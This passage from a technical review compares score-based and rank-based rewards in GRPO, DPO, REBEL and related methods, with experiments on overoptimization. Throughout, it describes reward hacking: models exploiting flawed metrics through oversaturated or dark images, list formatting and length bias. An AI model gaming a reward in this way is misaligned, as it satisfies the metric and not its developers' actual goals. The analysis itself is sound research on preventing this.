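| 2 | 0.58 | −0.19 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 0.53 | −0.56 | −0.45 |
| 4 | −1.73 | −0.93 | −1.34 |

With scores, the advantage of B's best output is 2.7 times that of A's best, although B's outputs barely differ. Win rates make the two prompts' advantages equal, but B's are still not small, because dividing by the standard deviation makes the squared advantages in any group average 1, whether they come from scores or win rates. Win rates therefore redistribute the training signal within a near-tied group without reducing its overall strength.

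Wang, Li and colleagues trained the image generator FLUX.1-dev with several rewards. With HPSv2, a predictor of human preference, the score kept rising while the images became oversaturated, and quality started to collapse around step 160. With UnifiedReward, the images became unnaturally dark. Pref-GRPO avoided both problems and did better on benchmarks. But it changed two things at once. It replaced scores with win rates, and it replaced a metric that scores single images with a judge that compares them.

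An additional experiment separates these changes. It converted the UnifiedReward scores themselves into win rates, so the metric stayed the same and only the magnitude was lost:

| Training reward | UniGenBench | GenEval | ImageReward | UnifiedReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 61.30 | 62.92 | 1.27 | 3.04 |
| UnifiedReward scores | 63.62 | 67.28 | 1.38 | 3.14 |
| Win rates from those scores | 64.32 | 68.13 | 1.39 | 3.20 |
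| Win rates from the pairwise judge | 69.46 | 70.53 | 1.44 | 3.26 |

On UniGenBench, which tests whether images match their prompts, Pref-GRPO beat training on scores by 5.84 points. Discarding magnitude accounts for 0.70 of those points, and the pairwise judge for the other 5.14. On GenEval, which also tests whether images match their prompts, discarding magnitude accounts for about a quarter of the gain.

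Wang, Li and colleagues attribute the improved stability mainly to the switch to relative comparison, because win rates computed from UnifiedReward scores already reduced the dark style substantially. Their sample images support this, but the benchmark gains are small. The model trained on these win rates also scored higher on UnifiedReward than the model trained directly on the scores. Ranking therefore didn't stop the model from raising the metric, and it may have helped mainly by making training more effective.

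Pref-GRPO also withstood some random error. When the experimenters reversed 10% of the judge's comparisons, Pref-GRPO's UniGenBench score fell only from 69.46 to 67.92. This is weak evidence about the effects of metric bias, because random reversals don't favor any particular feature.

*GRAPE* (2025), a paper on training models to rewrite search queries, supports the concern about small gaps. It found that similarity scores often fall into a narrow range, so normalizing them amplifies noise. Rewards based on ranks improved search results more steadily.

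GRPO limits the effect of outliers even when it uses scores. In a group of eight, no output can have an advantage above √7, or about 2.65, however extreme its score. With win rates and no ties, the maximum is 1.53, so ranking tightens an existing limit. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested several training methods with a reward that was deliberately easy to exploit. GRPO was more robust than RLOO, a similar method that subtracts a group average but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. The paper's explanation is that normalization dilutes extreme rewards. Normalization isn't a complete safeguard, since the collapse that Zhang and colleagues produced also occurred with GRPO.

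Within a group, every win for one output is a loss for another, so the average win rate is always one half. Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026) show in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* that training therefore can't change the average reward, although it still changes the model. An output only has to beat others from the same model. If a metric favors darker images, the darkest image in each group keeps winning even after all the images have become dark. A win rate against a fixed reference model, by contrast, stops rising once the trained model wins nearly every comparison.

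### Compressing high scores without discarding them

Developers can limit extreme rewards and still use magnitude. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, propose replacing a reward r with

u = log σ(r − r_ref)

The reference value r_ref is the reward of an answer that is already good enough for that prompt. Well below r_ref, u rises almost one for one with r, but above r_ref it levels off toward zero. Raising r from r_ref − 4 to r_ref − 2 adds 1.89 to u, while raising it from r_ref + 2 to r_ref + 4 adds only 0.11. The model therefore gains more from improving poor answers than from improving good ones.

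Suppose one answer beats the reference answer 99% of the time and another beats it 99.9% of the time. Training on the raw Bradley-Terry rewards with a KL penalty of weight 1 multiplies the second answer's probability relative to the first by about 10. With the transformed reward, the factor is only 1.01. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues doubt that a reward model can reliably distinguish two such answers, so the larger factor mostly amplifies noise.

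The experiments used reinforcement learning to train language models to be helpful or harmless, with various strengths of KL penalty. For helpfulness, r_ref was an estimate of the 85th percentile of rewards for the starting model's answers. For harmlessness, it was the reward of a standard refusal. At every KL divergence, models trained on the transformed reward had higher win rates against the starting model than those trained on raw rewards. This held whether the judge was a larger reward model trained on the same preference data or a general language model. Models trained on the transformed reward also relied less on two shortcuts that the reward models scored highly, formatting answers as lists and telling users to consult a professional.

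The position of the limit matters. If the reference is too low, training stops improving answers too early, and if it is too high, the transformation has almost no effect. Applying the log-sigmoid function with a reference of zero for every prompt made results worse, and subtracting r_ref without the function made no difference.

For a single metric, this transformation never changes the order of two answers to the same prompt. Synthetic preferences made from raw and transformed rewards would therefore be identical, and a DPO model trained on them couldn't benefit from the transformation. Reinforcement learning on the transformed reward limits high scores without discarding all information about their size.

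With two or more metrics, the transformation can change how answers rank. Suppose answer X beats the reference 90% of the time on both helpfulness and harmlessness, while answer Y beats it 45% of the time on one and 99% on the other. Their raw rewards have the same total, but the transformed total is higher for X, which is about 1.8 times as likely to beat the reference on both metrics if the two judgments are independent. A developer who wants preference labels from several metrics can therefore benefit from compressing the scores before ranking.

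### Errors that survive ranking

Applying any strictly increasing function to a metric's scores doesn't change which candidate scores highest or lowest, so preference pairs made from the best and worst candidates stay the same. An exploit that ranks first therefore becomes the chosen output whether its lead is 0.01 or 10 million.

This is enough to cause overoptimization. Suppose 99% of outputs are ordinary and their scores match their quality, which varies normally around 0 with a standard deviation of 1. The remaining 1% are exploits with a quality of −1, but they outscore every ordinary output. Picking the highest-scoring candidate then gives these results:

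| Candidates | Chance of picking an exploit | Average quality of the pick |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4% | 0.95 |
| 16 | 15% | 1.35 |
| 64 | 47% | 0.76 |
| 256 | 92% | −0.71 |

Quality rises and then falls, as it did when Gao, Schulman and Hilton trained models against proxy rewards. How high the exploits score doesn't change this.

Kwa and colleagues consider accepting only outputs that score above a threshold. They prove that if the score's error is independent of quality and has a sufficiently heavier tail than quality does, raising the threshold eventually makes the accepted outputs no better on average than a random sample. This applies to ranking too, because a score threshold and a rank threshold select the same top outputs. Ranking removes the incentive to seek more extreme scores, but it doesn't correct cases where errors put outputs in the wrong order.

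Light tails don't prevent ranking errors either. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which quality follows a standard normal distribution. The metric is exact for outputs more than one standard deviation from the mean, and for the rest it adds normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 2. The errors average zero at each level of quality. Yet almost all the very highest scores belong to mediocre outputs with large positive errors, so selecting outputs above a very high threshold again gives no improvement. They think this kind of dependence between error and quality explains why Gao, Schulman and Hilton observed overoptimization even though reward models seem to have light tails.

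Errors near the top of the ranking do the most harm. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) compared patterns of error and found that mistakes among the highest-scoring outputs may look harmless while the policy is near the reference model but make the win rate collapse as KL divergence grows. A metric that ranks the best outputs correctly can guide training even if it is unreliable on the rest. For preference pairs, picking the chosen output correctly therefore matters more as the number of candidates increases.

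*Whether or Where?* (2026) examined where this decline begins when developers pick the best of N answers. In one experiment with Tulu, a family of open models, the decline began at about 68 candidates when the scorer saw both question and answer, but at about three when it saw only the answer. Picking the best of N uses only the order of the scores, so a poor metric can do harm at ordinary sample sizes even when magnitude has no influence.

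*GARDO* (2025), a paper on image generation, shows that if the reference model gives two outputs the same probability, the best model under a KL penalty gives them a probability ratio of e^(gap / beta), where the gap is the difference between their scores and beta is the weight of the penalty. If the metric ranks the two outputs in the wrong order, the worse one becomes more probable, and the gap determines by how much. When the gap is discarded, training still favors the worse output, but it aims for the same probability ratio for every error.

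Discarding magnitude can make small errors worse. With beta at 0.1, training on raw scores would multiply the probability ratio between the best and worst outputs by 164 for prompt A, but by only 1.07 for prompt B. With one best-against-worst pair per prompt, IPO multiplies both ratios by 148. Ranking therefore barely reduces the change for A, and it turns B's 7% change into a 148-fold one. If the scores had a wider scale, ranking would reduce A's change more, but it would still give B's gap the same weight as A's.

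Discarding magnitude can amplify a small bias in the metric. Suppose a metric adds 0.005 to the score of the longer output. The bonus would have little effect on training with raw scores. But when two outputs differ by less than 0.005 in quality, the longer one is labeled as preferred, and training on rankings gives that label the same weight as any other.

### Ranking and fixed data

Comparisons between DPO and reinforcement learning often confuse the effect of ranking with the effect of fixed data. Developers commonly sample all the candidates for DPO once, from the starting model. Reinforcement learning keeps sampling from the current model, so it continues to search for high scores as the model changes. Developers can combine either source of samples with scores or with order:

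| Source of samples | Scores | Order only |
|---|---|---|
| Current model | RLHF, ordinary GRPO | Pref-GRPO |
| Starting model | Losses that keep the score | Standard DPO on metric labels |

If a standard DPO model shows less reward hacking than an RLHF model, either difference could be responsible.

Fixed data limit the search because the metric can reward only the outputs it has scored. A dataset with 60,000 prompts and five candidates per prompt contains 300,000 outputs. An exploit that the starting model produces once in 10 million outputs has about a 3% chance of appearing in that dataset. In reinforcement learning, a single appearance can make the exploit more common in later samples, where it earns more reward.

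Picking the best of n samples has a similar limit, since it can make an output at most n times as probable. With 16 candidates, an exploit that occurs once in a billion outputs would occur at most 16 times in a billion. Zhang and colleagues prove a related bound and conclude that picking the best of n avoids severe catastrophic Goodhart even if scores are heavy-tailed. The protection comes from the limited number of samples and not from discarding magnitude, because the highest-scoring sample is also the highest-ranked. This exact limit doesn't apply to DPO trained on the selected outputs, because DPO can widen their margins over rejected outputs indefinitely and shift probability to outputs outside the data.

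Fixed data do not protect against common exploits. Outputs differ in length for nearly every prompt, so a metric that favors length can bias thousands of pairs. Developers also weaken whatever protection fixed data do provide whenever they sample new candidates from a partly trained model and label them with the same metric.

To isolate the effect of ranking, an experiment must keep the metric and the source of samples the same and change only the use of magnitude. The test of win rates made from UnifiedReward scores did this with fresh samples and found a small improvement. Zhao, Khalman and colleagues made a similar comparison with summaries sampled once from a fine-tuned model, and the loss that ignored magnitude also did slightly better. Neither comparison was made at equal KL divergence, so they can't establish whether ranking delays the decline in quality or only changes how quickly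 training reaches it. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues did compare models at equal KL divergence, but they tested only raw and compressed scores, so it remains unclear whether compressed scores work better than ranked pairs.

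## What ranking cannot express, and losses that keep the score

Converting scores to ranks limits the influence of extreme values, but it also removes differences that developers may care about. Suppose the rejected answer in one pair contains a dangerous medical error and the rejected answer in another contains a spelling mistake. Each pair yields one "chosen over rejected" label, and DPO initially gives both pairs the same weight. If training can fix only one of these errors, nothing in the labels favors fixing the medical one.

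### Why order alone cannot settle trade-offs

In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) formalize this problem as an impossibility theorem. They distinguish ordinal labels, which record only which answer is better, from cardinal labels, which also record by how much. In their example, one model fixes a critical medical error, an improvement worth 100, while another makes two small improvements worth 0.2 each. The second model wins on two of the three prompts, although the first model's improvement is worth far more overall.

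They prove that no algorithm using only ordinal labels can always select the most preferred available model, however many labels it has. The proof uses two models, one that answers prompt 1 better and one that answers prompt 2 better. Two developers agree on which answers are better, but one cares more about prompt 1 and the other about prompt 2, so they want different models. Their ordinal labels are identical, so any algorithm gives both developers the same model, which is the wrong choice for one of them.

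The theorem assumes that a developer can compare any two models and that these preferences are consistent in a few standard ways. Together, these assumptions imply that a model's value is a sum of rewards over prompts. The theorem also depends on a trade-off between prompts, because if one available model gave the best answer to every prompt, ordinal labels could identify it. A real model has limited parameters and must stay near its reference model, so some trade-offs are likely, but the theorem doesn't show how often they occur or how much they matter.

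The Bradley-Terry model might recover the size of a difference, because it infers size from how often people disagree. But Whitfill and Slocum argue that people would be almost unanimous about both the spelling slip and the medical error, so the model would treat the two improvements as equally important. Most datasets also contain only one label per pair. If the labels come from a metric with fixed scores, repeated labels for a pair are always the same, so the model cannot infer the size of the difference from them.

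To show that trade-offs occur in practice, they tracked the DPO loss on 100 validation examples and found that it ended higher than it began on 27% of them. Every margin starts at 0, so the loss can end higher only if the margin has become negative. The trained model's implicit rewards therefore put 27% of the pairs in the wrong order. Trade-offs could cause this, but so could wrong labels or ordinary failure to generalize, so the result does not establish that trade-offs occur.

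### Measuring strength with willingness to pay

As a remedy, Whitfill and Slocum collected a different kind of label, the most that people said they would pay to get the better answer instead of the worse one. Money is useful here because $5 is worth five times as much as $1, whereas an answer rated 5 out of 5 isn't necessarily five times as good as one rated 1.

Five people labeled more than 25,000 pairs, and most pairs were labeled by only one person. The payments were hypothetical, and some labels used a reference improvement worth 1 instead of money. The labelers reported that stating an amount took only about 6–10% longer than choosing an answer. One high value, 6.34, went to a pair where the rejected answer to a programming question was just a spreadsheet error message. A low value, 0.13, went to a pair where both answers were accurate but one was more formal. On a small set that several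 people labeled, they agreed about 67% of the time, so the labels are quite imprecise.

Cardinal DPO (CDPO) trains each margin m toward the stated value w:

loss = (m − w)²

On held-out pairs, the squared error between CDPO's margins and the stated values was 56% lower than DPO's. Whitfill and Slocum conclude that the amounts contain information that Bradley-Terry can't recover from order alone. That seems right, but the 56% figure overstates CDPO's advantage, because its training minimized the same squared error. They also object to Bradley-Terry because the amounts don't follow a logistic distribution. However, Bradley-Terry assumes logistic noise within each comparison and makes no assumption about how differences vary from one pair to another.

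In a more direct test, labelers chose between two models that differed on only three prompts. CDPO put more weight on a model the labeler preferred in 90% of the 401 cases, and DPO did so in 83%. In the 48 cases where the two methods' results differed, CDPO did so 92% of the time and DPO 33%.

Whitfill and Slocum then trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on the full dataset:

| Measure | DPO (%) | CDPO (%) |
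|---|---|---|
| Favors the preferred answer | 51.1 | 51.6 |
| Same, weighted by willingness to pay | 52.8 | 56.7 |
| Same, weighted by importance | 46.0 | 49.0 |
| Same, for differences in substance | 44.8 | 47.2 |
| Same, for differences in style | 66.7 | 55.6 |
| Arena-Hard win rate | 3.8 | 5.9 |

CDPO got no more pairs right than DPO, but it did better on the pairs that mattered more, as judged by the labelers' amounts or by a language model, and worse on style. Both methods were close to chance overall, and the result depended on beta. With beta at 0.01 instead of 0.1, CDPO favored the preferred answer 65% of the time and DPO 50%, while at 0.25 both did so only 34% of the time. On knowledge and reasoning tests such as MMLU, the two methods differed by less than half a point.

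### Whether metric scores have comparable units

A metric pipeline discards scores it already had when it converts them into preferences. Keeping the scores would solve the problem if the developer only wanted the highest average score. But developers use a metric as a proxy for quality, and a score gap may not measure how much an improvement matters.

Whitfill and Slocum prove that two sets of rewards lead to the same preferences between models only if one equals the other multiplied by a positive constant, plus a number that may differ from prompt to prompt. A metric that lowers the scores of all answers to a hard prompt by the same amount therefore does no damage, because the gaps between the answers stay the same. But the multiplier must be the same for all prompts. A metric that spreads its scores twice as widely on legal questions as on cooking questions doubles the importance of legal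 questions. Dividing each prompt's scores by their own standard deviation, as GRPO does, also changes the relative importance of prompts.

Units can easily differ, as they do in FactScore, the metric for biographies. FactScore is the share of claims that are supported, so one false claim lowers the score by 0.1 in a biography with 10 claims but by only 0.02 in one with 50. In either biography, the drop is the same whether the false claim is a wrong middle name or an invented criminal conviction.

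Equal gaps in score may also mean different things at different points on the scale. Suppose one model raises an answer's score from 0.3 to 0.6 and another raises a different answer's score from 0.8 to 1.0. The first model's gain is larger, 0.3 against 0.2. If the developer squares the scores, the gains become 0.27 and 0.36, and the second model's is larger. Squaring these scores doesn't change the order of answers to any prompt, so the developer can't tell from the order which scale is right.

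Coarse ratings make this worse. *What Is Missing* (2026) found that ratings from 1 to 10 clustered heavily at 7 and 8. When most scores are one of two adjacent values, most gaps are 0 or 1, and a gap of 1 can represent either a trivial or a substantial difference.

Developers can avoid numerical scores by asking which of two preferences is stronger. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) uses these comparisons to set a required margin for each pair. The required margin for the stronger preference is the model's current margin on the weaker one, kept within fixed limits. This would distinguish the medical error from the spelling slip without scoring either. But it requires a judge who can compare importance across prompts, which a metric that scores one output at a time doesn't do.

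Discarding the scores also introduces an assumption, because it treats all gaps between them as equal. Developers therefore have to decide whether the metric's imperfect measure of those gaps is better or worse than treating them as equal.

### An offset in the DPO loss

Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset*, made a small change to DPO. Their method, ODPO, subtracts an offset from the margin:

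loss = −log σ(m − Δ), where Δ = α × f(score gap)

The function f increases with the score gap, and α sets the strength of the offset. When α is 0, ODPO is the same as DPO. In the simplest version, f is the gap itself, so a pair with a wider gap needs a larger margin to reach the same loss.

As in DPO, the margin has no finite target when the labels always agree. The offset only changes the size of each pair's gradient at a given margin.

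Amini and colleagues mostly used the logarithm of the gap, with α at 1. Any gap below 1 then has a negative offset, which reduces the pair's weight. At the start of training, the weight is gap / (1 + gap), so near-ties get almost no weight, much like a gradual version of a minimum-gap filter. The logarithm also makes the choice of units matter less, because multiplying all the scores by 10 adds the same amount, about 2.3, to every offset.

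### Fitting the margin to the score gap

Gao, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *REBEL*, replaced the DPO loss with regression, which fits a predicted number to a measured one. In each round, their method samples pairs of outputs from the current model, scores them and minimizes

loss = (m_t − score gap)²

Here m_t is the margin measured from the model at the start of the round, not from a fixed reference model. The loss therefore keeps each new model close to the previous one but does not tie it to the original.

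Reward model distillation uses the same squared loss with a fixed reference model and a fixed dataset:

loss = (m − score gap)²

*Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* proves that if the data cover every possible output, minimizing this loss gives the same model as reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. Distillation therefore gives each margin a finite target, but it again exposes training to extreme scores, which ranking avoids. The paper computes the score gaps with a reward model trained on preference labels. In a metric pipeline, developers could use the metric's scores instead.

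The paper also proposes a pessimistic version for cases where no single reward model is trustworthy. It uses a set of reward models and adds a second penalty:

loss = min over i of (m − gap_i)² + γ × KL(reference, trained)

The first part pulls the margin toward whichever reward model's gap is already closest to it. In practice, the experimenters chose the reward model once per small batch of examples. The second part averages over the reference model's outputs, whereas the usual KL penalty averages over the trained model's. It therefore heavily penalizes a model for making any of the reference model's common outputs very rare, which DPO's loss does not do.

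The table shows how these losses treat a large gap and a small one, using the best-against-worst pairs from prompts A and B, which have gaps of 0.51 and 0.007. Beta is 0.1 for all the losses. The pessimistic version also assumes one reward model, a γ of 0.01, and a prompt with only two outputs, which are equally probable under the reference model. As before, the weights omit constant factors.

| Loss | Starting weight, A | Starting weight, B | Best margin, A | Best margin, B |
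|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.50 | 0.50 | Infinite | Infinite |
| ODPO, offset equal to the gap | 0.62 | 0.50 | Infinite | Infinite |
| ODPO, offset equal to log of the gap | 0.34 | 0.007 | Infinite | Infinite |
| REBEL (first round) or distillation | 0.51 | 0.007 | 0.51 | 0.007 |
| Pessimistic distillation | 0.51 | 0.007 | 0.485 | 0.006 |

An offset equal to the gap barely distinguishes the two pairs, because both gaps are small compared with the margins that DPO produces. If the metric ran from 0 to 10 instead, the starting weights would be 0.99 and 0.52. Distillation changes the probability ratios by the same factors as training on raw scores, 164 for A and 1.07 for B, and pessimism reduces these factors to about 128 and 1.06. Multiplying the scores by 10 would have the same effect on distillation's best model as dividing beta by 10, so developers who keep the scores also have to choose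 a scale for them.

### Results when the scores are accurate

Amini and colleagues compared ODPO with DPO on movie reviews, using a sentiment classifier both to label the pairs and to measure the result. They trained with 14 values of beta and identified the best trade-offs, which were the results that no other result beat on both sentiment and KL divergence. ODPO produced all of these with 5,000 or 10,000 training pairs, and 66% of them with 7,500. When they trained another model to avoid toxic text, ODPO cut toxicity almost in half with 8,000 or 9,000 pairs, while DPO barely reduced it. With 10,000 pairs, DPO did nearly as well as ODPO.

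ODPO reached a sentiment score of about 0.8 at a KL divergence of 0.4 when its offset used the log of the gap, but needed a divergence of around 1 when the offset used the gap itself. A larger α gave higher scores but moved the model further from its reference.

For summaries, people provided the scores and GPT-4 judged the results. At five sampling temperatures, ODPO beat DPO in 51%, 50%, 62%, 48% and 57% of comparisons. With 100 prompts at each temperature, only the 62% result clearly differs from an even split.

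Gao, Chang and colleagues ran a closer comparison for metric pipelines. They sampled five answers per prompt from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, scored them with ArmoRM, and paired the best with the worst. They trained one model on these pairs with DPO and another with a single round of REBEL. REBEL's length-corrected AlpacaEval win rate was 48.3%, compared with 44.9% for DPO. On Arena-Hard, REBEL led by only half a point, 34.5% to 34.0%.

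They also compared the two losses with fresh samples, using reward-model scores for REBEL and only the order of those scores for DPO. GPT-4 compared the resulting summaries with human-written ones:

| Model size | Method | Win rate (%) | Reward-model score | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion | DPO, fresh samples | 47.2 | 1.73 | 29.7 |
| 1.4 billion | REBEL | 55.1 | 1.84 | 32.6 |
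| 2.8 billion | DPO, fresh samples | 63.1 | 2.37 | 28.1 |
| 2.8 billion | REBEL | 70.2 | 2.44 | 29.0 |

GPT-4 didn't supply the training scores, so these win rates are better evidence than the reward-model scores. They suggest that keeping magnitude can improve real quality when the reward model is reasonably good. But REBEL moved slightly further from the starting model, and its loss differs from DPO's in shape as well as in its use of magnitude.

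Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reward-aware Preference Optimization*, found that the shape can matter more. They treated a large reward model as the true judge of quality and used it for both labeling and evaluation. Besides DPO and the squared loss, they tested a loss with soft labels:

loss = −q × log σ(m) − (1 − q) × log σ(−m), where q = σ(η × score gap)

This resembles conservative DPO, except that the assumed chance of a wrong label depends on the gap. The loss is lowest when the margin equals η times the gap. On AlpacaEval prompts, the trained models beat their starting points at these rates:

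| Loss | 8 billion parameters (%) | 70 billion parameters (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 71.6 | 82.2 |
| Soft labels | 72.8 | 80.9 |
| Squared | 62.8 | 73.7 |

DPO matched the soft-label loss and clearly beat the squared loss, even though both alternatives had perfectly accurate score gaps. Dropping the size of the gaps therefore doesn't necessarily make a metric harder to raise. If ranking limits overoptimization, it must do so in some other way.

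Whitfill and Slocum found the opposite in a similar test. They used the same reward model to label UltraFeedback pairs and to evaluate the trained models. CDPO, which has a squared loss, improved the average reward by 50% more than DPO did, and did better after 2,000 steps than DPO did after 14,000. Its advantage was largest on pairs with wide gaps. Tuning may explain the conflict. Sun and colleagues searched for the best settings for each loss, whereas Whitfill and Slocum used one common recipe, which may have suited CDPO better. The data differed too, since Sun and colleagues sampled answers from the model they were about to train.

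### Results when the data are biased or noisy

The distillation paper tested what happens when preference data exaggerate or reverse the link between length and quality. The experimenters trained an "oracle" reward model on human judgments of summaries and relabeled the data with it. They then drew training sets of 30,000 pairs in which the longer summary won between 20% and 80% of the time. For distillation, they trained a new reward model on each biased set and took the score gaps from it. They used the oracle to evaluate the final models.

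When the longer summary won half the time or less, every version of distillation beat both DPO and IPO. Pessimistic distillation with five reward models, each trained on data with a different length bias, generally did best. On data that favored short summaries, training most often followed a reward model with the opposite bias, which may explain the improvement. When the longer summary won more than 60% of the time, ordinary distillation did best. DPO with the second KL penalty but without distillation did no better than the distillation methods, so the regression itself seems to matter.

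This experiment doesn't test a biased metric, because every label agreed with the oracle and the bias came only from which pairs the experimenters selected. If a metric favors long summaries, some labels are wrong and the gaps contain the same error, so distillation would reproduce it. The reward models also learned only from the order of each pair, so their advantage over DPO may come from limiting the margins rather than from extra information about magnitude.

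On data without an added bias, the gains were small. In a helpfulness test, ordinary distillation and DPO each won 48.2% of their direct comparisons. Pessimistic distillation with several reward models won 49.7% and lost 46.9%.

Viano, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information*, studied errors in the gaps more directly. Their main method, RDPO, has the same form as ODPO with an offset proportional to the gap:

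loss = −log σ(m − (β / β₁) × score gap)

A smaller β₁ means more trust in the scores. Viano and colleagues prove that accurate gaps can greatly reduce the data needed. When one answer is far better than another, people nearly always choose it, so their choices reveal little about the size of the difference. For example, at a reward difference of 10, the worse answer wins about once in 22,000 comparisons under the Bradley-Terry model. Known methods that use only order therefore need exponentially more data as the range of rewards grows, while a method that also uses accurate gaps avoids this exponential growth.

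With GPT-4's ratings from UltraFeedback, RDPO did best in three of six combinations of model and benchmark and came second or third in the others. The experimenters then swapped the scores of the chosen and rejected answers in 10% or 30% of pairs but left the preference labels unchanged. Performance fell quickly as the number of swaps rose when β₁ was 1/40, but the swaps had almost no effect when β₁ was 1/10. Adding random noise to the scores led to a similar conclusion.

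The difference follows from the formula. With beta at 0.1, the offset is four times the gap when β₁ is 1/40 and equal to the gap when β₁ is 1/10. For the pair from prompt A, swapping the scores reduces the starting weight from 0.88 to 0.12 when β₁ is 1/40, but only from 0.62 to 0.38 when β₁ is 1/10.

Viano and colleagues also prove that, however bad the scores are, some value of β₁ makes RDPO's theoretical guarantee about as good as DPO's. This is less reassuring for synthetic preferences, because the guarantee and the swapping experiment both rely on preference labels that stay reliable when the scores are wrong. In a metric pipeline, the label and the gap come from the same scores, so a reversed score gap also reverses the label. Relying less on the gap then leaves DPO training on the wrong label.

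### Whether keeping magnitude speeds up exploitation

None of these studies measures whether a model exploits a flawed metric sooner when training keeps the score gaps. Swapped scores and random noise don't give a model a consistent feature to exploit, and selecting biased pairs isn't the same as using a biased metric.

Sun and colleagues observed reward hacking. When they trained on fresh samples scored by a reward model learned from the preference data, the reward model's score kept rising while the true judge's score fell. The 8-billion-parameter models ended with win rates of 57–59%, compared with 75–78% when the true judge supplied the scores. This happened with both the soft-label loss and the squared loss, but these losses use magnitude, and there was no matching run that used order alone.

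Between the first and third rounds of REBEL training with ArmoRM, the AlpacaEval win rate rose from 48.3% to 49.7%, but the Arena-Hard win rate fell from 34.5% to 30.0%. Gao, Chang and colleagues suspect overfitting to the training set. They trained DPO for only one round on these data, so the results can't show whether ranking would have avoided the decline.

A direct test would train models with both kinds of loss on the same flawed metric and the same candidates, then have an independent judge compare them at equal KL divergence. The result probably depends on how far exploits outscore honest outputs. The target margin is 1/2 for every isolated pair in IPO, and the score gap in distillation. Distillation would therefore push the model further toward an exploit than IPO would if the exploit outscored the honest output by more than 1/2 on the metric's scale, and less far if the gap were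 smaller.

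## Overoptimization measured in models trained on ranked outputs

To observe overoptimization, researchers must measure quality repeatedly as training moves a model away from its reference. Several teams have done this for DPO and similar methods. People ranked the outputs in the earliest study, while later teams used metrics to rank X-ray reports and speech.

### Summaries ranked by people

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* set the baseline in 2024, using 92,000 pairs of summaries of Reddit posts with a human choice for each pair. The researchers fine-tuned Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, then trained each size separately with DPO, IPO and SLiC, whose loss drops to zero once the margin reaches 1. They tested seven values of beta for each combination of model size and method, for a total of 63 configurations. GPT-4 compared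 the models' summaries of 256 other posts with human-written ones. With 256 comparisons, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about three percentage points, so the pattern across many runs matters more than any single result.

With all three losses, the win rate rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. Runs with a loose constraint (low beta) did best after only 25% of the data, about 23,000 pairs, and then their win rates fell while the KL divergence kept rising. This happened within a single pass through the data, so training on the same pairs repeatedly can't have been the cause.

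The smallest model moved furthest from its reference and began to decline almost immediately. The 6.9-billion-parameter model declined less, and with IPO it showed little or no decline. IPO also generally ended closer to the reference than DPO at the same beta. Neither loss uses the size of the score difference between outputs, so the likely reason is that IPO sets a finite target for the margin.

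The experimenters fitted these results with a formula that Gao, Schulman and Hilton had found for reinforcement learning:

R(d) = d × (a − b × log d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence

Here R is the improvement over the starting model, and a and b are constants that depend on the model and the data. The original formula described the gold reward model's score, which the experimenters replaced with GPT-4's win rate. The improvement peaks at log d = a/b − 1, where the slope is zero. It disappears at log d = a/b, where the KL divergence is e², or about 7.4, times its value at the peak. The formula predicts that slightly overshooting the peak loses little of the improvement. A model that peaks at a KL divergence of 10 would keep 92% of its best improvement at 20, 61% at 40 and none at 74.

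This formula had half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence, but a quadratic curve in d fitted about as well. The results therefore support a rise followed by a fall, but they don't show that the curve has a logarithmic term.

Developers can't reliably find the peak by checking how often the implicit reward puts held-out pairs in the right order. For DPO and SLiC, this accuracy had little or no relation to the win rate. For IPO there was a weak positive relation, but only because larger models did better on both measures, and it disappeared among models of the same size. The loss was no better for finding the peak. *Preference learning made easy* (2025) attributes such mismatches to answers outside the data, which the loss doesn't cover.

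Length was only part of the problem. Adding a length penalty to the 2.8-billion-parameter model's training changed the trade-off between win rate and KL divergence, but it didn't prevent the decline and may have made it worse. An output's length predicted its implicit reward better in small models and in models that had stayed close to their reference. The experimenters suggest that a model relies more on simple features when it has limited capacity or is kept close to its reference.

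The paper also suggests why a low beta is risky. If a language model's next-token scores are treated as estimates of how good the finished output will be, the value of an unfinished answer combines the values of all possible next tokens, including many that never appear in the data. This combination is close to an average when beta is high and close to the maximum when beta is low, so at low beta a single overestimated token can determine it. The paper offers this as an interpretation and doesn't test it separately.

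People only chose between summaries, so these data never contained magnitudes. The experiment therefore shows that models can overoptimize when the labels record only order. It included no matching runs on graded scores, so it can't show whether scores would have made the decline come earlier or later.

### Larger and newer models

The same paper reports similar declines for DPO and SLiC in a different model, Gemma2-2b, trained on different data (human comparisons of dialogues). Shi, Land and colleagues (2024) later extended the finding to larger models in *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*. They trained versions of Command R with 7 and 35 billion parameters, using DPO, IPO and a loss like SLiC's. They then used a reward model to compare the trained models' answers to 433 prompts with those of other models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo.

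On UltraFeedback, the 7-billion-parameter model's results with both DPO and IPO could decline after 1,000 steps, about halfway through the data, when the gap between the chosen and rejected outputs' probabilities became too large. Shi and colleagues also related the win probability to the average log-probability of the chosen outputs. A quadratic curve had about 25% less error than a straight line at both model sizes. This is only modest evidence of a peak, because a quadratic always fits at least as well as a line.

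Researchers identified two warning signs of overoptimization that don't require a judge. The first is a fall in the entropy among the ten most probable tokens after an initial rise. The entropy rises as the chosen outputs' tokens lose their lead over other tokens, and when it then falls, other tokens have probably taken over. The second sign is a drop in the ten tokens' combined probability, which makes outputs more random and can cause a model to switch languages in the middle of an answer.

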